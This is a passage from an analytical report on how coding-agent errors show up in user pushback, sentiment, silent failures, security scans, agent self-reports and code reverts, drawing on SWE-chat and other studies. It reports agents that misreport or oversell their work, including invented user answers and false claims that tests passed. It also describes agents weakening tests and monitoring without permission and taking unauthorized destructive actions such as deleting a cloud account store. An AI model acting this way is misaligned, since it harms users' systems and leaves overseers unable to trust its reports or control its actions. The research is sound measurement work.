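| No pushback | Asks a question, or moves on to the next step | "Now add a login page" |

A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, chooses the label after reading the session up to that message. The researchers tested it on 100 messages that two people had labelled by agreement. It chose the right label for 67 and correctly judged whether the message was pushback for 79. The larger GPT-5.4 got 74 and 83 right, but the researchers preferred the cheaper model because each judgement requires reading a long transcript. People do better than either model, as two researchers who labelled 90 messages separately agreed on whether the message was pushback in 85 cases.

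About a fifth of the labels are wrong, so the 46% is approximate. If the model is equally accurate on pushback and on other messages, the true rate is about 43%. If all its errors were ordinary messages labeled as pushback, the true rate would be about 25%.

Even a labeller that applied these rules perfectly would count some messages that have nothing to do with an error. The rules count "actually, let's do X instead" as a correction, even if the agent did exactly what the user first asked. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewarding coding agents in training, treats a change of mind as neutral unless the user sounds dissatisfied. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) looks for actions that the user corrected, objected to or reverted.

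The choice matters because users often change direction. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled real sessions with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They found 3,037 changes of direction and, labelled separately, 1,088 corrections of how the agent had carried out the task.

A pasted error message may show that the agent's fix failed, or it may come from an old bug that the user wants help with. Cursor uses a language model to read users' replies and treats a pasted stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash) as a reliable sign that the agent failed. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found that their model often mistook pasted errors for negative feelings, so they removed the error text and judged only the words the developer had written.

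### The people and projects in SWE-chat

The September 2026 version of SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 public code repositories. The users published their sessions through a logging tool called Entire. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the 46% figure comes from those sessions alone. Most of the repositories hold applications or developer tools.

Pushback varies a lot with the kind of work. It follows 74% of prompts about an application's visible interface, perhaps because people often have to see a layout before they know they dislike it. The rate is the same for prompts about debugging version-control records, but 61% of those prompts come from the logging tool's own repository, so the rate may reflect one team's habits.

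Users push back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code as when they wrote much of it themselves, and the rate stayed fairly stable from January to September. Baumann and colleagues don't break the rate down by permission setting or by how experienced the user is, so their data can't show whether pushback replaces refusals when users turn off permission prompts.

Work can turn out well despite frequent pushback. A model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or higher on a success scale from 0 to 100, and human raters did the same for 88 of 100 sessions. Including the abandoned sessions missing from the dataset would lower these figures. Pushback follows nearly half of all prompts, so it can't be strong evidence of anything rare. By the formula used earlier for refusals, it can raise the estimated probability of an agent error by a factor of at most 2.2.

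### Angry messages and calm ones

An analyst could instead look for signs of emotion. Nam and colleagues did this at Google, studying 372 developers who wrote about 36,000 messages to an AI assistant in the company's own code editor between March and May 2025. A model rated each developer message that followed a reply from the assistant on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive.

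About 7% of all messages expressed negative sentiment and 1% positive. Developers used the assistant's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for only about 0.6% of messages. Sentiment therefore gave a signal more than 13 times as often as explicit ratings, with no extra effort from developers.

The researchers checked the sentiment scores in three ways.

| Compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | The two were significantly associated, but only 32 messages had both a rating and a non-neutral sentiment score |
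| Labels by two people, for 50 messages in each category | The model matched 85% of negative, 75% of neutral and 69% of positive labels |
| Whether the developer used the assistant again in the following four weeks | Developers with more negative messages were slightly less likely to return (correlation 0.15) |

The model may have missed many emotional messages. If the researchers chose the 50 neutral messages by the model's labels, as seems likely, about a quarter of the messages it labeled neutral expressed some feeling. Since it labeled about 75% of all messages neutral, it would have missed more than twice as many emotional messages as it found. The link with returning is also weak, because a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in who came back.

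None of these checks measured whether the assistant's answers were correct. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that contains a subtle mistake.

Many objections are also calm. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) labelled 17.9% of a random comparison sample of SWE-chat messages as showing dissatisfaction. If pushback does follow 46% of prompts, at least three fifths of it shows no clear annoyance. An analyst who looked only for anger would miss most objections, including polite ones about serious errors.

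### Objections traced to a mistake

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the objections that followed an actual mistake by the agent. It analyses 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. About 59% took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line. The command-line sessions include 5,785 from the first release of SWE-chat, so the two studies' data overlap.

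GPT-5.4 read each session and listed episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. Each episode had to be supported by quotations from the transcript. A second pass by the same model discarded nearly half of the 29,896 candidates. Many of the discarded candidates were faults the model had identified but the developer had not complained about. Others depended on facts outside the transcript, such as whether the agent had really edited a file. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

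| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed a problem in the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer had requested | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
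| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because an episode can have more than one label. In about 15% of episodes, the model labeled an unclear or incomplete request as a cause of the problem. One developer asked whether a page could have pagination, and the agent made new items load as the user scrolled. The developer then had to ask how to get to the next page.

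These episodes are much rarer than pushback in general. Command-line sessions contained about five episodes per 100 user messages, whereas pushback follows about 46 of every 100 prompts in SWE-chat. Even at four objecting messages per episode, they would account for fewer than half of the objections. The rest may be changes of mind, small complaints or mistakes that the stricter method missed. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different periods and sets of users.

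### How much damage the mistakes did

GPT-5.4 also judged how serious each episode was.

| Outcome | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| No harm | 0.08% |
| Cost only the developer's effort or trust | 90.50% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.44% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% (11 episodes) |
| Not visible in the transcript | 0.91% |

About one in 12 of these episodes involved damage of any kind, usually something like a broken build that the developer had to fix before continuing. About one in 1,500 involved damage that was hard to reverse.

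Yang and colleagues followed up cases from SWE-chat in which a user challenged the agent's report of its own work and the agent admitted that the report was wrong. These cases took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 more minutes of recorded activity, excluding time the agent spent waiting for the user. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average. A false report can also leave a serious problem in place. In one case, the agent described a fix as deployed and healthy while the old version was still running in production.

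Severity was the least reliable label in Tang and colleagues' study. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' agreed answer in only 64 of 100 episodes, and the two experts had initially agreed in 71. The boundaries between severity levels are hard to draw. GPT-5.4 labeled the pagination case as only wasted effort, but the agent had already changed the code, so a reviewer could reasonably have called it damage that was easy to reverse.

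The count of 11 is especially uncertain. At a rate of 0.07%, a random sample of 100 episodes would probably contain no hard-to-reverse damage, so this test couldn't measure how well the model detects it. The researchers also repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, and both models classified fewer than 2% of episodes as hard-to-reverse damage. Such damage was clearly uncommon among these complaints, but the true number could be many times 11, since 2% of the full dataset would be about 320 episodes.

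In most of the 11 episodes, the agent did something it had no authority to do, such as publishing a release without confirmation, or rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. In five of them the damage reached systems outside the project. One developer wanted to let customers log in without a password. The agent changed the settings of the cloud service that stored the customers' accounts, which replaced the whole account store and lost the existing user data. The developer objected angrily after the loss, then noticed that the agent's next changes would delete the store again.

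As with refusals, an early objection can hide the harm it prevents. If a developer objects before the agent applies a proposal that would have destroyed a database, the proposal counts as wasting only effort. The 90.5% also doesn't account for harm that nobody had noticed by the end of the session. In the online shop, a complaint about the deleted discount module might look trivial that day but turn out weeks later to concern the missing sales tax.

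Tang and colleagues report that only 9% of episodes had a visible resolution, and that 91% of those needed explicit pushback from the developer. The study only included mistakes that a developer had objected to, so it left out any bugs that an agent found and fixed before anyone complained. The 91% figure is therefore not strong evidence that users have to catch agents' mistakes.

The data also miss errors that developers fix without telling the agent. A developer who sees a wrong variable name may just change it, as most students in the planted-bug experiment first edited the code by hand. Tang and colleagues expect their data to cover small coding errors less well than broken instructions and unrequested changes, because people tend to fix the small errors themselves and complain about the others. This may partly explain the large share of broken instructions in their results.

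Users also leave many false reports unchallenged. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from separate SWE-chat sessions against the records of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

### Editors and the command line

Developers object to coding agents' mistakes more often in an editor than on the command line, but the command-line mistakes they object to are more likely to cause damage beyond the code.

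| | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Median user messages per session | 3 | 5 |
| Episodes per 100 user messages | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| Episodes with any damage | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| Of these, damage beyond the code being worked on | 16% | 41% |
| Of these, damage to systems outside the project | 1.6% | 7.8% |

An agent on the command line often deploys software, changes the project's history or calls outside services, so its mistakes can spread further. In an editor, the developer can usually see the code and object to a faulty line at once.

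Across all episodes, about 1.5% of those in editors and 3.2% of those on the command line involved damage beyond the code, so a complaint on the command line is about twice as likely to concern such damage. But users complain so much less often there that the rate of these complaints per user message is nearly the same, at about 1.9 per 1,000 in editors and 1.6 on the command line. A company that ranked its tools by number of complaints would think the command line much safer.

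The two groups also used different agents and did different work, so the setting may not have caused these differences. But the main differences in the kinds of mistake remained when Tang and colleagues compared only sessions recorded with the same logging tool.

The number of episodes per 100 user messages fell by about 12 between February 2025 and April 2026, based on the researchers' fitted line. Agents probably improved, but the mix of settings also changed as developers moved to the command line. A complete move would by itself lower the rate by about eight per 100 messages. Broken instructions made up a growing share of episodes in both settings, so the move alone doesn't explain that increase.

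### Whether one episode predicts the next

Tang and colleagues also looked at consecutive sessions in the same repository. When a session had at least one episode, the next session also had one in 51.9% of cases, compared with 33.6% when the first session had none. This is evidence that pushback can be a leading signal, because the first session ended before the second began.

An episode of pushback is a weak warning of another. If the overall rate of episodes stays steady, about 41% of sessions contain one. A rule that flagged every session following an episode would catch 52% of the sessions that had another and wrongly flag 34% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, compared with 4.5 for a refused command in the earlier example.

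Differences in project difficulty could explain the whole pattern. Suppose half of all sessions come from difficult projects, where 62% of sessions contain an episode, and half come from easy ones, where 20% do. Suppose also that sessions within a project don't affect each other. The next session in a project would still contain an episode about 52% of the time after a session with one, and about 34% of the time after a session without one, almost exactly the published figures. This happens because a session with an episode is more likely to come from a difficult project.

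A demanding developer would produce the same pattern as a difficult project. So would a developer who works in long sessions, since every extra message is another chance to object. The second session may also continue an unfinished task from the first, so the user could be complaining twice about the same bug.

Pushback could be a useful signal even if one session has no effect on the next. A manager could use it to find out which projects are difficult, though one who already knows would gain little from learning that yesterday's session went badly.

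The same kinds of mistake also recur, which a general tendency to complain wouldn't explain. When two consecutive sessions both contained episodes, a malformed command was about four times as likely as usual in the second if there had been one in the first. For faulty code, the factor was 1.6. In one session, an agent working in PowerShell, the Windows command shell, joined its commands with a symbol that its version of the shell didn't accept. The agent may well make the same mistake the next day unless someone adds a note to the project's instructions. A team can act on a recurring complaint like this even if it doesn't help predict a disaster.

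The result is much less useful for predicting serious harm, because Tang and colleagues measured whether a second episode followed, and most episodes only wasted effort. If an earlier episode makes later ones more frequent but no more severe, hard-to-reverse damage would occur in about one in 1,500 sessions after an episode and one in 2,300 otherwise. These estimates rest on only 11 cases. A better test would compare sessions by the same developer on the same project, with similar tasks and lengths, and count later damage instead of later complaints.

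### Whether pushback predicts the fate of the code

Wang and colleagues compared users' reactions with what happened to the agent's code. They divided OpenHands conversations into segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent said it was finished. A model labelled the user's next message without seeing the outcome. The researchers could tell what happened to the code in about 6% of the segments, and they used that outcome as a proxy for success.

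| User's next message | Cases | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asks to undo or remove work | 193 | −13 percentage points |
| Corrects how the agent carried out the task | 1,088 | −3 points |
| Clarifies or restates the request | 1,100 | −2 points |
| Changes direction | 3,037 | −1 point |
| Expresses frustration | 842 | +1 point |

Only the first difference is statistically significant, and it is partly circular, because a user who asks the agent to remove code will often end up without that code. A correction gives the agent a chance to repair the work before anyone merges it, so the small difference for corrections doesn't mean that users were wrong to make them.

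Frustration had no visible link with success, which is a reason not to treat an angry message as more serious than a calm one. The two may still differ in ways this measure doesn't capture.

Code survival does not show whether the agent acted safely. The success rate was five percentage points higher in sessions where the agent had taken risky actions without permission than in sessions where it had not. Users may keep code that does what they wanted, even if the agent put a production database at risk while writing it.

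## Errors that draw no objection

Refusals, interruptions and pushback only cover errors that a user noticed and chose to complain about. To count the errors users let pass, researchers have to look for failures in work that nobody objected to.

### Silent failures in ordinary chat

The largest search of this kind covers general chat, where coding is only one of many subjects. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public dataset recorded between April 2023 and May 2024, and found failures in 62,557. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12%, the user reacted, for example by correcting the answer or repeating the request. In the other 9%, the user caught some problems and missed others.

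Language models identified the failures in two stages. Three models first tagged each conversation with up to 63 signals, 50 about the AI's replies (such as a factual error or a missed intention) and 13 about the user (such as frustration or a correction). Claude Opus 4.6 was then given a short report of the tags, without the conversation, and classified whether a failure had occurred and whether the user had reacted. A wrong answer could count as a failure even if the user said thank you, as long as the models detected the mistake.

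When GPT-5.4 repeated the second stage, it agreed with Opus on 94% of conversations. But both models read the same report, so they would probably repeat any mistake in the tags. When they read the conversations without the report, agreement fell to 86%. Potts and Sudhof reviewed conversations by hand to develop their categories, but they tested the final labels only by comparing one model with another.

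The most common silent failure was the "walkaway", in which the user stops replying although the problem seems unresolved. A user who got a good enough answer and closed the window would leave the same record, so some of these conversations may not have failed.

Users also had little chance to object, since they sent only one message in 63% of the conversations. Among the rest, the share of failures that drew no objection fell to 50%.

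Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the one-message requests to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible by their definition. But the original users never saw the new answers, so they couldn't object to them. The rerun is evidence that newer models fail less often, but it doesn't measure whether users notice more of the failures.

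### Why coding may differ

Coding gives users more ways to notice a failure, such as crashes and failed tests, and a typical session has several turns in which they can complain. Among the ten most common subjects in WildChat, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. The share of coding failures that draw no objection could therefore be well below 79%.

A chat user can read the whole answer, but a coding agent may change dozens of files and describe the changes in a single paragraph. Even on short tasks, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment left most of the hidden bugs in place.

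Users of coding agents can stay silent for several reasons, and each leaves a different trace.

| Reason for silence | Example from the online shop | Where a trace may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The user cannot see the error | The checkout page looks right but charges the wrong tax on discounted orders | Later tests, accounts or customer complaints |
| The user does not check | A developer merges the change before a deadline without opening it | A very short gap between the agent's last edit and the merge |
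| The user trusts the agent's report | The agent writes that all tests pass, although it ran none | The list of commands, which contains no test run |
| The user fixes the error quietly | A developer corrects a wrong variable name by hand | The difference between the agent's code and the committed code |
| The user leaves | A developer gives up and writes the module alone | A session that ends without a commit |

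An error that the user fixes by hand usually does no further harm, but one that nobody catches stays in the project and can become a lasting defect. To measure how often the agent fails, an analyst should count both.

Leaving out sessions that users abandoned can considerably inflate the average success rating. The sessions in SWE-chat average 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that this average would fall to 65.9 if abandoned sessions missing from the dataset made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%.

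### Security flaws and steady pushback

Security flaws are easy to miss because a page with a flaw often works just like one without it. Baumann and colleagues looked for them in SWE-chat with Semgrep, a static analyser that checks source code for patterns of known weaknesses without running the code. They scanned each project before and after every commit and counted the new findings in the files that the commit changed.

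| Who wrote the committed code | New findings per 1,000 added lines | Findings removed per 1,000 added lines | Prompts followed by pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 0.12 | 0.04 | About 46% |
| Developer and agent | 0.15 | 0.08 | About 46% |
| Agent, at least 99% | 0.47 | 0.08 | About 46% |

Commits written almost entirely by the agent introduced about one finding per 2,100 lines, compared with one per 8,300 lines for developers working without the agent's code. This difference was not visible from the pushback rate alone.

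However, the human-only sessions are a poor comparison for pushback. None of the agent's code reached those commits, so users must have been objecting to something else, such as an explanation or code they discarded. A fairer comparison is between sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and those in which it shared the work. The rate of findings was still about three times as high when the agent wrote nearly all the code, and users pushed back about as often in both groups.

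A Semgrep finding shows that code resembles a known weakness, but an attacker may be unable to exploit it. A commit without findings can still contain serious flaws that match none of Semgrep's patterns, such as a page that lets one customer read another's orders.

The findings also vary in importance. One rule, which flags automated build files that refer to an outside component by a movable tag, produced 33% of them. The component's owner could later attach that tag to different code. This weakness is usually less urgent than code that lets an attacker run commands on a server, which Semgrep also found. Baumann and colleagues don't break down each rule's findings by who wrote the code, so agents may have had more findings partly because they wrote more build files.

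Differences in commit size may also distort the rates. The overall rate was 0.13 findings per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate. If that is an average over all added lines, the commits written almost entirely by agents contributed at most about 6% of the lines, although they came from 41% of sessions. The other commits must then have been much larger. They may have included generated files or copied libraries, which can add thousands of lines without any findings, making the rate look low. The published rates also don't adjust for programming language or type of project.

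The comparison is therefore weak evidence that an agent writes less secure code than a developer would on the same task, but better evidence that a team can't use its pushback rate to judge security. To learn whether users object less to flawed code, researchers would have to look at individual commits and compare the messages before those with confirmed flaws to the messages before those without.

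### When the agent reports success

A user who can't inspect everything often relies on the agent's own account of its work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested such accounts by giving nine recent models 69 long programming tasks. Each task had 5 to 15 steps that built on the agent's earlier code. In one, the agent wrote an interpreter for the programming language Lua, then updated it through four later versions. After every step, the researchers ran a separate set of checks, most of which the agent had not seen.

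Claude Opus 5.5 classified the agents' final reports for a sample of 2,157 steps, without knowing which model wrote each report or whether the step passed.

| Final report | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Calls the step complete and names no failing check or missing requirement | 52% |
| Names a failing check, missing feature or other problem | 26% |
| Blames the time limit | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

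Agents also reported completion without naming a problem in 73% of the steps they passed, so the failure rate was only slightly lower for steps with such a report (57%) than for all steps (65%). For Claude Opus 5.5, the rate was 26% with such a report and 43% overall, while for Grok 4.7 it was 82% and 86%. A user who learns to trust one agent's reports could therefore be badly misled by another's.

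An agent's report can mislead without containing a false statement. Agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In a task about arranging elements on a web page, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. The public tests had only two cases of that kind, while the hidden tests had 22. Qwen 3.8 Max put the arguments of an email command in the wrong order to match a test it had written itself, although the correct specification was in its workspace. A user could have read an accurate report that all the tests passed and still had broken software.

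The 52% probably overstates how often an ordinary user would be misled, because the tasks were unusually long and the standard was strict. Where the task was to make code faster, 88% of failed steps produced correct output but did not beat the researchers' own solution. Earlier mistakes also carried over. Agents passed 70% of steps that followed a pass but only 14% of those that followed a failure, so some reports may have described the new work correctly while missing an old defect.

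*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real sessions by the AI research organisation Transluce, defines overselling as giving a reasonable user a better picture of the work than the agent's own records support. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, or about 86. In 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions, the rate was 0.1%, or about four. The two groups used different models for different work, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

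Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of agent reports, far above Transluce's 1.8%. Transluce counted a case as severe only if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or involved blatant conduct, such as inventing test results. A second model also challenged every severe rating and could overturn it. The 1.8% therefore leaves out many smaller misstatements that could still stop a user from looking for a mistake.

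Users do catch some severe cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an agent whose tool for asking the user questions was broken. The tool returned 16 empty answers, and the agent recorded a specific choice by the user for each one. The user, who had never been asked anything, then asked where the answers had come from. People can easily recognise an invented account of their own decisions, which makes it easier to catch than an invented test result that looks the same as a real one.

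An agent can also remove the warning that would have prompted an objection. Transluce found severe cases of agents weakening tests, reviews or other monitoring without permission in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. If an agent turns off the failing tax test in the online shop, the developer sees no test failures and has no obvious reason to object.

### Errors that show early or late

Even an attentive user may have nothing to object to for a while. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,184 failed runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on each run, and two people checked them against the full record.

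In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half had reached a point from which the agent never recovered. Where a visible sign of failure appeared, it typically came around step 16. Most of the models dated from 2025, so newer agents may make errors, and show signs of them, at different steps.

In one run, the agent had to build a website inside an existing project. Its command to enter the project's folder failed without printing an error, and it built the whole site in the wrong place. Someone watching the agent would have seen apparently normal progress until step 23, when Git couldn't save the work because the folder wasn't a repository.

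Zhao and colleagues also asked another model to judge from the steps so far whether a run was already beyond recovery. They first gave the model only the task's name, then added the task's main requirements.

| Cause of the failure | Share detected from the task's name | Share detected with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| A false assumption | 15% | 32% |
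| Missing knowledge or ability | 12% | 30% |
| An ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |

Environment problems are easier to detect than ignored requirements because the agent's own actions usually show that something is wrong. An ignored requirement can look like ordinary work to anyone who doesn't know about it. A user normally knows the request better than an outside monitor does, but this helps only if the user checks the result against the request. A beginner may also not know about a requirement that every expert would take for granted, such as subtracting a discount before calculating sales tax.

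Users of coding agents probably notice a crash or a misplaced button within minutes, which fits the high rate of pushback on interface work in SWE-chat. Wrong results for unusual inputs appear only when someone enters those inputs, and a security flaw may stay hidden until a reviewer or an attacker finds it. A log of objections will therefore overrepresent errors that are easy to see. Some of these are serious. For example, a business notices a missing production table almost at once, but its objection comes after the damage has occurred.

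### When silence is informative

When a user does not object, the odds of an error can be updated as they were for refusals, but the multiplier is now (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

Suppose 20% of the page layouts an agent produces are wrong, and users object to 80% of the wrong layouts and 20% of the good ones. If a user stays silent, the chance that the layout is wrong falls from 20% to about 6%. But users who can't see a security flaw will object about equally often whether or not the code contains one, so their silence leaves the chance of a flaw roughly unchanged.

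Silence also seems to mean different things from different users. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how skilfully people used AI in about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. Their main results exclude two large groups of unusual conversations, leaving about 21,000. The last row of the table below, calculated from their figures, covers only conversations with no visible sign of failure.

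| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Failures with no sign from the user | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Chance of a failure if the user gives no sign | About 21% | About 28% |

When the least fluent users raise no objection, the estimated chance of failure falls only from 24% to 21%. For the most fluent users, it falls from 64% to 28%, so their silence is much more informative. Their silent conversations still fail slightly more often than those of the least fluent users, probably because they attempt harder tasks. The average difficulty was 3.1 on a five-point scale for the most fluent users and 1.5 for the least fluent.

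The comparison between the two groups is partly circular, because the rating model counted refining answers over several messages as a sign of fluency and passive acceptance as a sign of its absence. Objecting to a bad answer would therefore tend to raise a user's rating. A separate test of skill would avoid this problem, but researchers would still need to study coding sessions to learn whether the pattern holds there.

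A coding tool could make silence more informative by recording whether the user opened the changed files or ran the program. If the user looks at a finished web page and doesn't object, that is reasonable evidence that the layout is right, but much weaker evidence that the code behind it is correct.

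## Reverts, restored checkpoints and discarded code

A team may discover an error weeks after the session that produced it. If the team then removes the faulty change, the project's history may hold evidence that no session log contains. People also discard a lot of agent code before merging it, by closing a pull request, restoring a checkpoint or leaving the code uncommitted. These acts show that somebody didn't want the code, but they usually don't show why.

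### Finding reverts in a project's history

Git's revert command writes a standard message with the words "This reverts commit" and the identifier of the reverted commit. An analyst can search for that phrase but will miss reverts where the developer rewrote the message or put the old code back by hand. LLVM, a large compiler project, uses a script called *revert checker* that looks for commit identifiers and pull request numbers in messages. The project's developers expect it to catch about 80% of reverts.

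*Characterizing and identifying reverted commits* (Yan, Xia and colleagues, 2019) added a second method that compares the code itself. It counts a commit as reverted if, in at least one file, a later commit removed exactly the lines it had added and restored exactly the lines it had removed. This caught a case in the data-processing project Hadoop where the developer wrote that they were reverting an earlier merge but didn't give its identifier. But the method also counts a commit that changed 50 files as reverted even if someone later undid its changes to only one of them, and it misses a revert that restores nine lines out of ten.

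Developers often undo work by hand. *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs* (2020) looked at bug fixes in code that developers had restructured. In 9% of cases, the fix restored the earlier code, and none of those fixes was an explicit revert.

Other reversals do not appear in the shared history. If an agent makes a change and undoes it within one pull request, squashing the commits at the merge hides both steps. Developers can also delete a recent commit from their own copy of the project before sharing it, and work discarded before any commit never enters Git. In the online shop, a developer who notices the missing sales tax might add it back in a commit called "Fix checkout totals". A count of reverts would not include this error, even though it reached customers.

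### Why teams revert changes, and how soon

Teams revert only a small share of commits. *Why are Commits Being Reverted?* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) found that six projects reverted 1–5% of their commits. *Code Revert Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Pei, Alamir and colleagues, 2023) reported a share below 4% at J.P. Morgan.

Shimagaki and colleagues identified 13 common reasons for reverting. Some, such as a compilation error or an incomplete fix, point to faulty code. But teams also revert temporary workarounds and features they turn out not to need. The mix of reasons varied widely between projects. The researchers thought better communication within teams could have prevented many of the reverts.

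Yan and colleagues found that developers reverted 3,171 (2.5%) of 125,241 commits in ten open-source Java projects. They estimated that 1,223 of the reverted commits (39%) had introduced a defect, with the share ranging from 16% to 55% across projects. They identified these commits by tracing the lines changed in later bug fixes back to the commits that wrote them. This method may miss some defects, because a team that reverts a faulty change may never make a separate bug fix. It can also identify the wrong commit as the source of a defect.

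The other 61% may not all have been changes of plan, because many reverts give no clear reason. *ReDef* (2025), a dataset of defective code changes built from reverts, started with 6,257 reverted commits and kept 3,164, dropping most of the others because the reason for the revert wasn't specific enough. Together, these studies suggest that about 40–50% of reverts can be tied to a defect, but nobody has published a reliable figure for the share caused by changed plans.

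Most defects probably never lead to a revert. If one in ten commits in the projects Yan and colleagues studied introduced a defect, developers reverted fewer than 10% of the defective ones. They must have fixed the rest another way or left them in place.

Reverts also come late, with median delays of 1 to 35 days across Shimagaki and colleagues' projects. In the Linux kernel, *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) found medians of 20 days for one kind of tool-assisted patch and 250 days for another. If a team's median delay is 35 days, fewer than half of the eventual reverts of last month's commits will have happened yet, so a recent fall in its revert rate may only reflect the delay. A change also gets harder to remove over time, because other code comes to depend on it.

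### The census of agent commits

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories for commits made with AI agents. They compared commits made with Claude Code, OpenHands and the open-source command-line tool Aider with human commits in the same projects.

| Agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Agent commits that mention a bug fix | Human commits that mention a bug fix |
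|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 37.6% | 30.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 48.2% | 35.9% |

Developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones and Aider's 82% less often, but they reverted OpenHands' commits 34% more often. Khosravani and Mockus regard the first two results as strong signs of stability. They suggest that OpenHands does worse because people often use it in new projects, where developers experiment more. In 19 of the 28 projects they sampled, people started using OpenHands within 30 days of the project's creation.

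That explanation is incomplete, because the human commits came from the same projects and should include experiments too. It could still be right if OpenHands' commits came mostly from the newest projects and the human commits from older ones. OpenHands also seems to make larger commits, which contain more that can go wrong. In a small sample, its median commit added 52 lines, compared with 28 for people. Per line of code, OpenHands may do no worse than the people it works with.

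The OpenHands figure is also based on a fairly small number of reverts. If the rate covers the 20,863 OpenHands commits in the archive's October 2025 version, developers reverted about 288 of them, and would have reverted 215 at the human rate. A few teams removing failed experiments could account for the difference.

Agents' commits may also have had less time to be reverted, because agent use grew quickly and the average agent commit is probably newer than the average human one. Khosravani and Mockus compare commits from the same periods, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

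Revert rates from different sources are hard to compare. Greptile's *Agent leaderboard* (2026) reports 1.19 reverts per 1,000 merged pull requests for Codex in April 2026, about a ninth of the census rate for Claude Code. But Greptile counts pull requests and the census counts commits, so the gap doesn't show that Codex writes better code.

### Which commits come before bug fixes

Khosravani and Mockus also looked at every human commit that fixed a bug and checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. If an agent made 30% of a project's commits, it should have made about 30% of those previous commits by chance. Claude Code made only a third as many as chance would predict, or 10% in this example. The ratio of actual to predicted commits was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. The researchers take this as evidence that agents don't systematically introduce more defects than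 people.

The bug-fix ratios don't match the revert rates very well. Aider has the lowest revert rate relative to people but the highest bug-fix ratio. If both measures tracked faulty code closely, they should rank the agents in the same order.

The fact that a commit came just before a bug fix is also poor evidence that it caused the bug. It may have changed an unrelated part of the file, and the faulty line may be years old. People also tend to work on a file in bursts. A developer who makes two commits to the checkout page and then fixes an old bug there adds another case where a human commit preceded a human fix. This lowers the agent's ratio even if the agent's code is just as buggy.

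Counting only human bug fixes creates another bias, because agents often repair their own work. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied pull requests that fixed earlier ones and found that people made 27% of the fixes to agents' work and 89% of the fixes to human work. If the same percentages applied in the census and agent code were as buggy as human code, leaving out the agents' fixes would produce a ratio of about 0.3 in projects where agents made few of the commits, close to the 0.33 for Claude Code.

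This calculation is only illustrative, because most of the pull requests came from other agents. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, also found that people make most of the later changes to agent code. If people also make most of the bug fixes, the bias is smaller.

Khosravani and Mockus call the bug-fix ratios their weakest evidence of code quality. The archive lacks 15–46% of the more recent commits, so it often shows the wrong previous commit. They compared their method with a more precise one that traces individual lines, and in 99% of 357 cases the two agreed on whether a person or an agent had made the earlier change. But the precise method attributed only about four of those changes to agents, so labeling every change as human would have produced the same level of agreement.

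### Task choice, review and attribution

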